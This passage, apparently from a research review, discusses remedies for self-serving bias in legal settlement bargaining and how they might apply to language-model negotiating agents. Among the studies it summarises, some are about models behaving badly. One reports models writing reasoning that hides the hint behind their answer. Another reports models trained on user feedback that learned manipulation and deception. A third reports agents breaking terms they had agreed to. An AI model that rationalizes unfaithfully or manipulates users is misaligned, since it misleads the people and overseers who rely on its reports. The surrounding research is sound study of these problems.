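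In theory, a player with a share s of the pair's combined strength wins the fight with probability s and earns 100s² tokens on average after costs. The coin flip is worth 50 tokens on average, so the stronger player should refuse it if their share is above about 71 percent. In some pairs in the experiment, the players had 60 and 40 percent of the strength, so fighting was worth 36 tokens to the stronger player and the coin flip was better for both. In others the split was 80 and 20 percent, so fighting was worth 64 tokens to the stronger player and only 4 to the weaker.

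| | Strengths 60 and 40 percent | Strengths 80 and 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| How often theory predicts that pairs use the coin | Always | Never |
| How often they used it | 63% | 40% |
| Tokens left per pair, no coin available | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Tokens left per pair, coin available | 75.8 | 76.1 |

The coin flip saved a great deal in both groups, but the 180 students used it less when one side was much stronger. When a pair fought, the stronger player was usually the one who had refused the coin flip.

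The students' choice of procedure therefore followed their interests, but this doesn't quite show that their fairness judgments were self-serving. Kimbrough and colleagues did not ask the students which procedure was fair, and a strong player can reject a coin toss that she considers fair. The strong players who accepted the coin toss weren't necessarily being generous either, because fights used up more tokens than the theory predicts, which made the coin toss a better alternative to fighting than the theory implies.

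Self-serving judgment would make refusals more common. Each student in the experiment knew both players' strengths exactly, but litigants have to guess. If two evenly matched players each believed they had 75 percent of the total strength, both would expect about 56 tokens from a fight and would turn down a coin flip that was actually better for them than fighting.

### Accepting a bad result from a fair procedure

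A procedure can settle a dispute only if people accept results they would have rejected as proposals. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) tested this in *Fair Procedures* with games involving lotteries. In one, two people both gained by coordinating, but each preferred a different arrangement. People accepted and rejected proposals in much the same pattern whether the even-handed option was an equal division or an unbiased lottery, so in this game they treated the lottery as an acceptable substitute for equal division.

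In another game, a random draw determined the offer, and people were more willing to accept a lopsided offer if the draw was unbiased than if it favored one side. For example, an offer of $2 out of $10 might seem tolerable if every division had been equally likely, but insulting if the draw was weighted toward low offers.

Bolton and colleagues conclude that people judge the fairness of a procedure separately from the fairness of an allocation, although the two are linked. This helps explain how a procedure could work on people whose fairness judgments remain self-serving. A plaintiff can still think she deserved $40,000 and accept $25,000 from a method that gave both sides an equal chance. However, the games in their study used simple sums of money and lotteries whose fairness anyone could check. A litigant has to decide whether an arbitrator or a splitting formula is unbiased, and that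 judgment could be self-serving too.

Those lotteries don't show whether people keep a promise when doing so means giving up a whole prize. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), 198 students competed in equally matched pairs for 100 tokens. A coin toss assigned the prize, but either player could reject the result and fight. The loser of the toss got nothing, while a fight was worth 25 tokens on average in theory, so a student who cared only about money would never accept a loss.

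| | Automatic toss | Optional toss, free | Optional toss, 5 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the pair saw a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds with no fight | 54% | 41% | 20% |

More than half of the students who lost the toss gave up the prize. The fee raised this share, probably because students who were willing to pay for a toss mostly meant to abide by it. A fee might therefore be a good way to find partners who will keep an agreement. But the fee also put most pairs off tossing at all, so there were more fights overall.

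The same two students played together for 30 rounds, so a student who accepted a loss in one round could hope the other would do the same later. Strangers in a single lawsuit don't have this reason to accept a loss, so the experiment probably overstates how often they would keep a similar non-binding agreement.

### Normative disagreement between learning agents

Ana and Ben's problem also arises between AI systems. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, imagine companies that each train a negotiating system and deploy it without consulting one another. Each system pursues a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by everyone's payoffs. One company might choose the total payoff and another the payoff of whoever is worse off. Normative disagreement arises when the systems follow inconsistent welfare functions.

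Some bargaining problems leave no room for self-serving fairness judgments. Suppose two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each values going together to their favorite at 3, going together to the other concert at 2, and going separately at 0, so their positions are symmetric. A shared coin toss gives each of them 2.5 on average, and every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores who is who, favors it.

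In an asymmetric bargaining problem, where the two sides' positions differ, each option can have a principle behind it. Suppose the payoffs are 4 and 1 at the Bach concert and 2 each at the Stravinsky concert. Bach gives the larger total, and Stravinsky is better for whoever is worse off. An even coin flip gives the two sides 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their payoffs (4.5, compared with 4 for either concert). An even coin does not always maximize the product of the gains, however. In Ana and Ben's problem, doing so called for odds of only 8 percent.

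Stastny and colleagues trained small learning agents, not language models, on four games. Two were social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma, which have only one obvious way to cooperate. Agents that had trained separately still cooperated. The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems, where separately trained agents did slightly worse together if they shared a welfare function and much worse if they didn't.

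The agents failed in two ways. In the repeated concert game, one could keep choosing Bach while the other kept choosing Stravinsky, and both earned nothing because neither had learned how to respond to the mismatch. In the other bargaining game, the agents collected coins on a grid, and some coins required both agents but rewarded one of them more. An agent that cared about equality would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take other coins alone. An agent with a different welfare function sometimes classified such moves as cheating and punished them, although the other agent was acting on an impartial principle.

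Stastny and colleagues' solution is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version starts with one welfare function from a list of acceptable ones. If the other agent seems to be following a different welfare function, it picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behavior it classifies as real cheating. In the concert game, agents with this policy failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common.

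This flexibility makes an agent exploitable. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents can each be flexible, accepting either principle, or insist on the principle that favors their own principal. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either deal, the average payoffs are as follows, with Ana's first:

| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent is flexible | 6.5, 3 | 5, 4 |
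| Ana's agent insists | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

Ana does better with an insistent agent if Ben's is flexible, and with a flexible agent if Ben's insists. Ben faces the same choice. Each company therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent first and let the other adapt, but if both do this, they get the worst result in the table. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off between avoiding exploitation and cooperating reliably fundamental, and it remains even when agents can adapt.

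An agreement made in advance removes the trade-off only if it binds both sides. If Ana's and Ben's companies both commit to an even lottery, neither can gain by deploying a stubborn agent later. Stastny and colleagues discuss a similar idea, higher-order norms, which govern how agents that follow different norms should deal with one another.

The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators rarely do. Their disagreements also came from the welfare functions the researchers assigned them, not from bias. But a company that sincerely judges the most profitable of several principles to be the fairest would build that self-serving judgment into its agent before the first negotiation.

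Language models can argue about principles, which Stastny and colleagues' agents could not. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of language-model agents debate how to allocate beds, drugs and nursing hours among eight hospital patients. They built the cases so that no allocation was best under every welfare function. One agent received documents on an ethical framework. The other had either no framework or instructions to favor certain demographic groups over medical need. After three rounds, the agent with the framework had moderated the biased agent's proposals but had not fully persuaded it.

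Agents' choices did not consistently follow their assigned framework. This is a reason to agree on a procedure instead of a principle, since two agents could both accept that the total should be as large as possible and still apply that principle differently.

### Protocols for language-model agents

Companies increasingly use Agent2Agent, a protocol Google announced in 2025, to let their agents deal with one another. It standardizes how agents find each other and exchange messages but sets no rules for the bargaining itself. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding rules for which messages an agent may send and when. A checking program blocks any message that breaks the rules before it reaches the other side.

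They tested this on two small Llama models, with 30 negotiations per condition. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally gives a total of 300, while giving each agent the good it prefers gives 400. The table shows how the models did without rules, with rules, and with rules and the checking program:

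| | No rules | Rules | Rules and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: agreements | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: share of best total, when they agreed | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout: agreements | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout: share of best total, when they agreed | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The rise in agreements is too small to be good evidence, since it amounts to two or three negotiations out of 30. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three Llama 3.1 transcripts that had counted as failures and found that two contained real agreements their software had missed, which makes the rise even smaller. The improvement in Llama 4 Scout's deals is more convincing. Without rules, both models did about as well as if they had split everything equally.

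The researchers also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every time, so a principal who looked only at the results would have noticed no problem. But a bid of 100 for an item worth 90 could lose the principal money if a rival bid 95. Even a well-designed procedure can fail to protect a principal whose agent doesn't understand it.

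In a harder task, three agents had to agree on exactly how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts. Current frontier models are much more capable than the two in this study and might do it easily.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the procedure for the agents. No published experiment appears to have asked bargaining language models to choose a procedure themselves before they know which one favors them.

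### Agreements that never take effect

Two agents can agree in conversation without committing to anything. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries whose agents negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets. When two agents accept a proposal, software translates it into specific terms and checks whether those terms are possible. Only signed terms that pass the check take effect.

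A deal can then fail in two ways. Kong and colleagues call the first a superficial agreement trap, in which the agents agree on something like broader market access, but the software finds no valid term to carry out. In the second, an execution-binding failure, the terms are valid but produce little. Suppose an exporter that can make 100 units promises 60 to one country and 80 to another. If both orders have equal priority, the simulation scales them down to about 43 and 57, so both buyers get less than agreed.

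Kong and colleagues compared five kinds of agent, three of which ran on GPT-4o mini, by how often their proposals won acceptance and by an index of their countries' economic health at the end:

| Agent | Agreement rate | Final economic index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Hand-coded rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with memory of the current simulation | 80% | 60.2 |
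| The researchers' own agent, which learns from past results | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of the deals. Their table only partly supports this. Both measures rank the five agents in the same order, but the agreement rate doesn't show how large the differences are. The last two agents are five points apart in agreements but more than eight points apart on the index, which is nearly three times the difference that memory made. The transcripts of failed deals are better evidence that an accepted proposal may change nothing.

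An agreement on a procedure is especially prone to this failure because it can be so vague. Two agents might agree to "let a fair process decide" without naming the process, the possible outcomes or the person who runs it. The losing agent can then sincerely claim to have meant something else. Agents may also break clear terms. In Sajja and colleagues' catering simulation they often did, even when the terms were easy to satisfy, and the prompts that curbed this significantly reduced their earnings.

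Ana's and Ben's agents could avoid both problems by writing the lottery into a program that also carries out the result. Each agent's software picks 0 or 1 at random and sends the other agent a digital fingerprint of its choice, a code that matches only that number but doesn't reveal it. After exchanging fingerprints, the agents reveal their numbers. If the numbers are equal, Ana's deal takes effect, and otherwise Ben's does. The toss is fair as long as either number is random, and neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. Albayaydh and Zhao's auction rules use the same method to stop bidders from changing their bids late.

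Whoever reveals second learns the result first and could refuse to finish, so the program has to count a refusal as a loss. The numbers should come from an ordinary random-number generator, because a language model that chooses them itself may follow patterns that an opponent running the same model could predict.

With AI agents, it may be harder to find a moment when neither side can tell which procedure suits it. An agent with the case file could simulate each proposed procedure many times within minutes, whereas a person may need weeks to learn how a particular arbitrator tends to rule. If the arbitrator is a language model, the agent may be able to run that same model. Companies whose agents will bargain repeatedly would therefore do better to agree on a procedure before any case file exists. If they can't, they could have fresh copies of a model choose the procedure without telling the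 copies which side they represent.

An experimenter could test how much the timing matters by having some pairs of agents choose between the two rules in Ana and Ben's problem before they learn their positions, and other pairs afterward. If the agents that already know their positions each argue for the rule that favors their own side, the experimenter should ask them privately which rule is fairer. Agents that name the same rule are only bargaining hard, whereas agents that still disagree hold self-serving judgments about the procedure itself. In either case, the experimenter should let some of the lotteries turn out badly for one side and record whether that side's agent carries out the deal.

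## Which remedies depend on human motivation

Researchers developed these remedies for people, who like to be right, dislike uncertainty and want to win. A language-model agent may have none of these motives, but its instructions or training may make it behave as if it had them. The remedies worth trying on it depend partly on whether it behaves this way.

### The transfer argument

Without experiments on pairs of bargaining models, a prediction that a remedy will work on them has to rest on an argument from people. For listing weaknesses, the argument goes:

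1. People fail to settle partly because they neglect evidence against their own side.
2. Listing weaknesses helps because it makes them attend to that evidence.
3. A model agent that represents one side also neglects such evidence.
4. Listing weaknesses makes the model attend to it.
5. So listing weaknesses will help model agents settle.

The other remedies address different causes. Delaying role assignment keeps negotiators from learning their side too early, a neutral assessment gives them an outside view, and agreeing on a procedure in advance commits them to it. The argument for warnings is that models lack the self-regard that makes warnings less effective on people.

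A remedy may still work where the cause it targets is absent, if it also works in another way. For example, the 1997 weakness-listing text also told students which way their forecasts were probably wrong, and a model could follow that hint even if it had not neglected the weaknesses in its own case.

### What motivation does to people

Wanting to win seems to make the bias worse. Engel and Glöckner describe experiments by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated a cheating case for either the university or the accused student, and were told to be fair and objective. Being assigned a side was enough to make participants want that side to win, and those who wanted it more were more biased.

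If the bias came only from wanting one's own side to be right, paying people to be accurate should remove it. Engel and Glöckner tested this on 92 students who had just sketched a pleading for the prosecution or the defense. The students could then earn €100 by correctly predicting the verdict, and had nothing to gain from favoring their former side. Of those assigned to the prosecution, 56 percent predicted a conviction, compared with 40 percent of those assigned to the defense. This gap of 16 percentage points was no smaller than the 14-point gap in an earlier experiment that paid €5.

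The experimenters paid the €100 in only one case out of ten, so a correct answer was worth only €10 on average. Students took about 40 seconds to read and answer the question, up from about 24 seconds with the smaller reward. With so few students, the gap could also have arisen by chance (p = .07 on a one-sided test), though it matches the earlier result.

Time seemed to matter more than money. In both experiments, the faster half of the students showed a clear bias, and the slower half showed no detectable bias. The experiments can't show whether thinking longer corrected the bias or whether less biased students took longer because they found the case harder.

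Engel and Glöckner explain the bias as people discounting evidence that doesn't fit their story, which they can do without wanting to win. Spamann likewise prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after the role and any motive that came with it are gone. If people can be biased without a motive, models can be too, so we can't expect models to be unbiased just because they want nothing.

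Some motives that affect the bias are unrelated to winning. One is the need for closure, which Stark and Milyavsky measured and which a definite answer for either side would satisfy. People with a strong need for closure tend to form a view early and keep it, and a lawyer usually hears her own client's version first. The students averaged 3.78 on the six-point need-for-closure scale (standard deviation 0.42). The fitted results imply a gap between the two sides' valuations of about $15,200 among students one standard deviation above the average and about $3,200 among those one below.

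The weakness list still worked for students with a strong need for closure. Stark and Milyavsky suggest that these students can consider the other side when asked, even though they prefer certainty. A remedy may therefore work without changing the motive that contributes to the bias.

Practicing lawyers have further reasons to be optimistic. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite Loftus and Wagenaar's view that lawyers "need to feel and display overconfidence" to attract and keep clients. Lawyers also have a duty to advocate zealously, and they may overestimate their control over a result that depends on a judge or jury. In *Insightful or Wishful*, lawyers who put their chances at 86 to 100 percent reached their goals only 70 percent of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

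If Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues are right that investment in real cases made these lawyers resist the exercise, a model agent should respond more like the students, since it has no clients to impress and no months of work to justify. But the lawyers' exercise also differed from the students'. Spamann notes Eigen and Listokin's point that lawyers choose their cases, so a lawyer's belief in a case may be why she took it rather than a result of taking it. Asking lawyers to list weaknesses both in their own cases and in similar cases handled by strangers would better show how much investment matters.

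### Whether models have such motives

The best evidence that models lack these motives comes from repeating experiments that shift people's opinions by changing their motivation. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, with no assigned personality, the texts and questions from four political studies of 8,558 people. In one study, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation had moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. No model's pattern of answers had a strong positive correlation with people's, and most correlations were weak.

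These models had no party to be loyal to, so reminding them of party loyalty could have little effect. But a bargaining agent always has a side, so the experiment is better evidence about a model that has not been given a role than about one that represents a plaintiff.

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that did have roles and found that they answered questions more benevolently than people do. The researchers then rewrote the models' personas to be antisocial, self-interested and tolerant of harm. The three models tested this way moved toward the human average but never past it, which suggests that ordinary training leaves models with a strong tendency to avoid selfishness.

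Even when models show a bias like people's, it may work differently. In the foraging game, Okada and colleagues found that the human bias came from the partner who had chosen the safer place, who claimed 47 percent of the credit for a harvest but accepted only 30 percent of the blame for an attack. Among AI agents, the partner in the safer place took almost the same share of credit and blame, and the small bias came from the partner in the riskier place.

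One objection is that a principal's interest can distort an agent's judgment even if the agent wants nothing itself. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes assigned roles as "cognitive priors", assumptions that shape reasoning from the start. It also argues that models inherit from human text the habit of blaming their own failures on circumstances and others' failures on character.

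Models can also rationalize. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested models on multiple-choice questions that contained a hint favoring one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. An assigned role could have the same effect, since an agent for the plaintiff knows which answer would help its client before it starts to reason.

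Reward can have a similar effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained models to earn good ratings from users. The models' written reasoning consistently justified whatever training had rewarded, even if that meant misreading the situation. The researchers compare this to human motivated reasoning, but warn that written reasoning may not reveal how the models reach their answers.

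*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about bargaining. A buyer and a seller, each with a price limit, negotiated over cheap goods such as a kilo of rice. Every item was worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reached deals in 97.5 to 100 percent of negotiations in every condition.

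The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. Training only the buyer lowered the price by about 45 percent of the gain available from trade, which is 45 cents if an item is worth $2 to the buyer and $1 to the seller. Training only the seller raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the gain, depending on the training method. With one of these methods, the untrained buyer paid more on average than the item was worth to it. When the researchers trained a single model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals against itself, and the combined gain fell by up to 14 percent of the available amount.

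Partisan people similarly do well against an opponent who gives way and reach impasse against one who doesn't. But these agents knew their own limits exactly, so they had no disputed facts to misjudge. The training taught them to make harder demands, which does not show that it biased their beliefs. The objection is therefore strong when applied to how agents bargain, but much less certain when applied to how they judge.

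### How secure the argument is for each remedy

| Remedy | Cause it acts on | In people | In model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing weaknesses | Neglected evidence | Likely for predictions, doubtful for fair values | Plausible, but untested in bargaining |
| Warning | Self-regard, which blocks the warning | Only part of the reason warnings fail | Uncertain |
| Delayed role assignment | Early knowledge of one's side | Likely, though the effect on settlement may be small | Present when the prompt gives the role first |
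| Neutral assessment | Lack of an outside view | Likely | Present, but agents may override the outside view |
| Agreeing on a procedure first | Lack of commitment | Well supported in simple games | Present whenever an agent can gain by backing out |

The least certain assumption behind listing weaknesses as a remedy is that the model will act on its list. Hills found that models mention contrary evidence when asked, but Mirtaheri and Belkin's results show that what a model writes may not be what determines its answer.

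For warnings, the doubtful premise is that models have nothing like self-regard, given the preference for an assigned identity that Lehr and colleagues found.

Delayed role assignment is the best-supported remedy, provided that the agent making the valuation doesn't know its side. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* shows that asking a model to pretend it doesn't know something is not enough. GPT-4.1 made decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without their race and gender in the prompt. Including these details shifted its answers by an average of 3.85 on a scale of how strongly it leaned toward yes or no. Asking it to answer as if it didn't know them increased the shift to 9.24. The valuation therefore has to come from a fresh copy of the model that hasn't been told its side.

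In the same experiments, the models usually accepted the answer from the uninformed copy, but some overrode it in a minority of cases and sided with the user's stated opinion. A plaintiff's agent could likewise find reasons to disregard a neutral forecast of $30,000.

Agreeing on a procedure is the remedy that depends least on human psychology, because software that carries out the result binds an agent regardless of its goals or fairness judgments.

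### Why a corrected belief may not change the demand

Correcting what an agent expects from a judge does not guarantee that it will ask for less. Engel and Glöckner found a large gap between beliefs and offers in a small experiment with 29 students. After sketching their pleadings, the students tried to settle a criminal case with a fine of 0 to 100 daily units. Prosecution interns named the lowest fine they would accept, and defense interns named the highest they would pay. If the two figures overlapped, the fine was their midpoint. Otherwise the judge would decide, and a conviction usually meant 100 units.

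On average, prosecution interns demanded 70.0 units and defense interns offered 18.4, a gap of nearly 52 units. The prosecution interns put the probability of guilt at 65 percent, and the defense interns put it at 49 percent. If each side had multiplied its probability by 100 units, the gap would have been 16 units. Much of the gap therefore came from something other than beliefs about guilt.

Half of the defense interns offered nothing, perhaps because they thought a defender shouldn't accept any punishment. Engel and Glöckner argue that exaggerating could only hurt one's own side, because it made a deal less likely. But the midpoint rule can reward exaggeration, as in the accident case, so some students may have exaggerated on purpose.

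An agent's concession strategy can have the same effect. Suppose a plaintiff's agent opens at $80,000 and lowers its demand by $5,000 at each of the next five exchanges, ending at $55,000. Correcting its forecast from $45,000 to $30,000 lowers the least it should accept by $15,000. But if its demands never get near that limit, the correction won't change the talks.

The agent's language may not reveal the problem either. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the model wrote nearly identical pleasantries before and after profit training, but after training its offers went past what the other side could accept.

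### When only one side corrects itself

Correcting an agent's bias, even accurately, can cost its principal money if the other side doesn't correct its own agent. Suppose a judge would award $30,000 on average, but the plaintiff's agent expects $45,000 and the defendant's agent expects $15,000, so each is off by $15,000 in its principal's favor. The defendant then corrects its agent, which now expects to lose $30,000. Assume that each agent will accept any deal better than the trial it expects, and that they settle halfway between their limits if those limits overlap.

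The table shows what the defendant pays on average, including its own legal fees if the case goes to trial:

| Trial fees for each side | Neither agent corrected | Only the defendant's agent corrected | Both agents corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $35,000 (trial) | $35,000 (trial) | $30,000 |
| $10,000 | $40,000 (trial) | $37,500 | $30,000 |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $37,500 | $30,000 |

With fees of $10,000, the correction leads the two sides to settle instead of going to trial. Before the correction, the plaintiff's agent would accept no less than $35,000 and the defendant's agent would pay no more than $25,000. Afterward, the defendant's agent will pay up to $40,000, so they settle at $37,500. The defendant saves $2,500 compared with going to trial. The plaintiff, whose side corrected nothing, gets $17,500 more than the $20,000 it would have kept after a trial.

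With fees of $20,000, the two would have settled without the correction, so it avoids no costs and the defendant pays $7,500 more. With fees of $5,000, the plaintiff's remaining error is larger than what the two would save by settling, so the case still goes to trial.

If half of a company's disputes were like the $10,000 case and half like the $20,000 case, correcting only its own agent would cost the company an average of $2,500 per dispute. It would break even only if three-quarters were like the $10,000 case. The company therefore has a reason to leave its agent biased unless the other side also agrees to a correction.

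A skillful agent could avoid some of this loss by using the corrected forecast only as a private limit. With fees of $20,000, it could keep bargaining as before and still settle at $30,000. With fees of $10,000, it could hold out for the plaintiff's minimum of $35,000 and save $5,000 instead of $2,500.

Current models might give way to an overconfident opponent even when they have an accurate forecast. In some of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations, one untrained agent knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own. The better-informed agent should have had the advantage, but it kept only 28 to 42 percent of the available gain. The researchers think it moved toward the ambitious opening offers of an opponent that didn't know how much was reasonable. This evidence is indirect, because knowing the opponent's limit is different from knowing what a judge will award.

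It may also be unclear which agent needs correcting. Spamann points out that a gap between two sides' predictions doesn't show that both are biased. Suppose the plaintiff's agent correctly expects $30,000 and the defendant's agent wrongly expects $15,000. With fees of $10,000 each, they settle at $22,500, which is $7,500 too little for the plaintiff. Correcting only the defendant's agent would raise the settlement to $30,000. But if a mediator told both agents to allow for $15,000 of optimism, their forecasts would swap and they would settle at $22,500 again.
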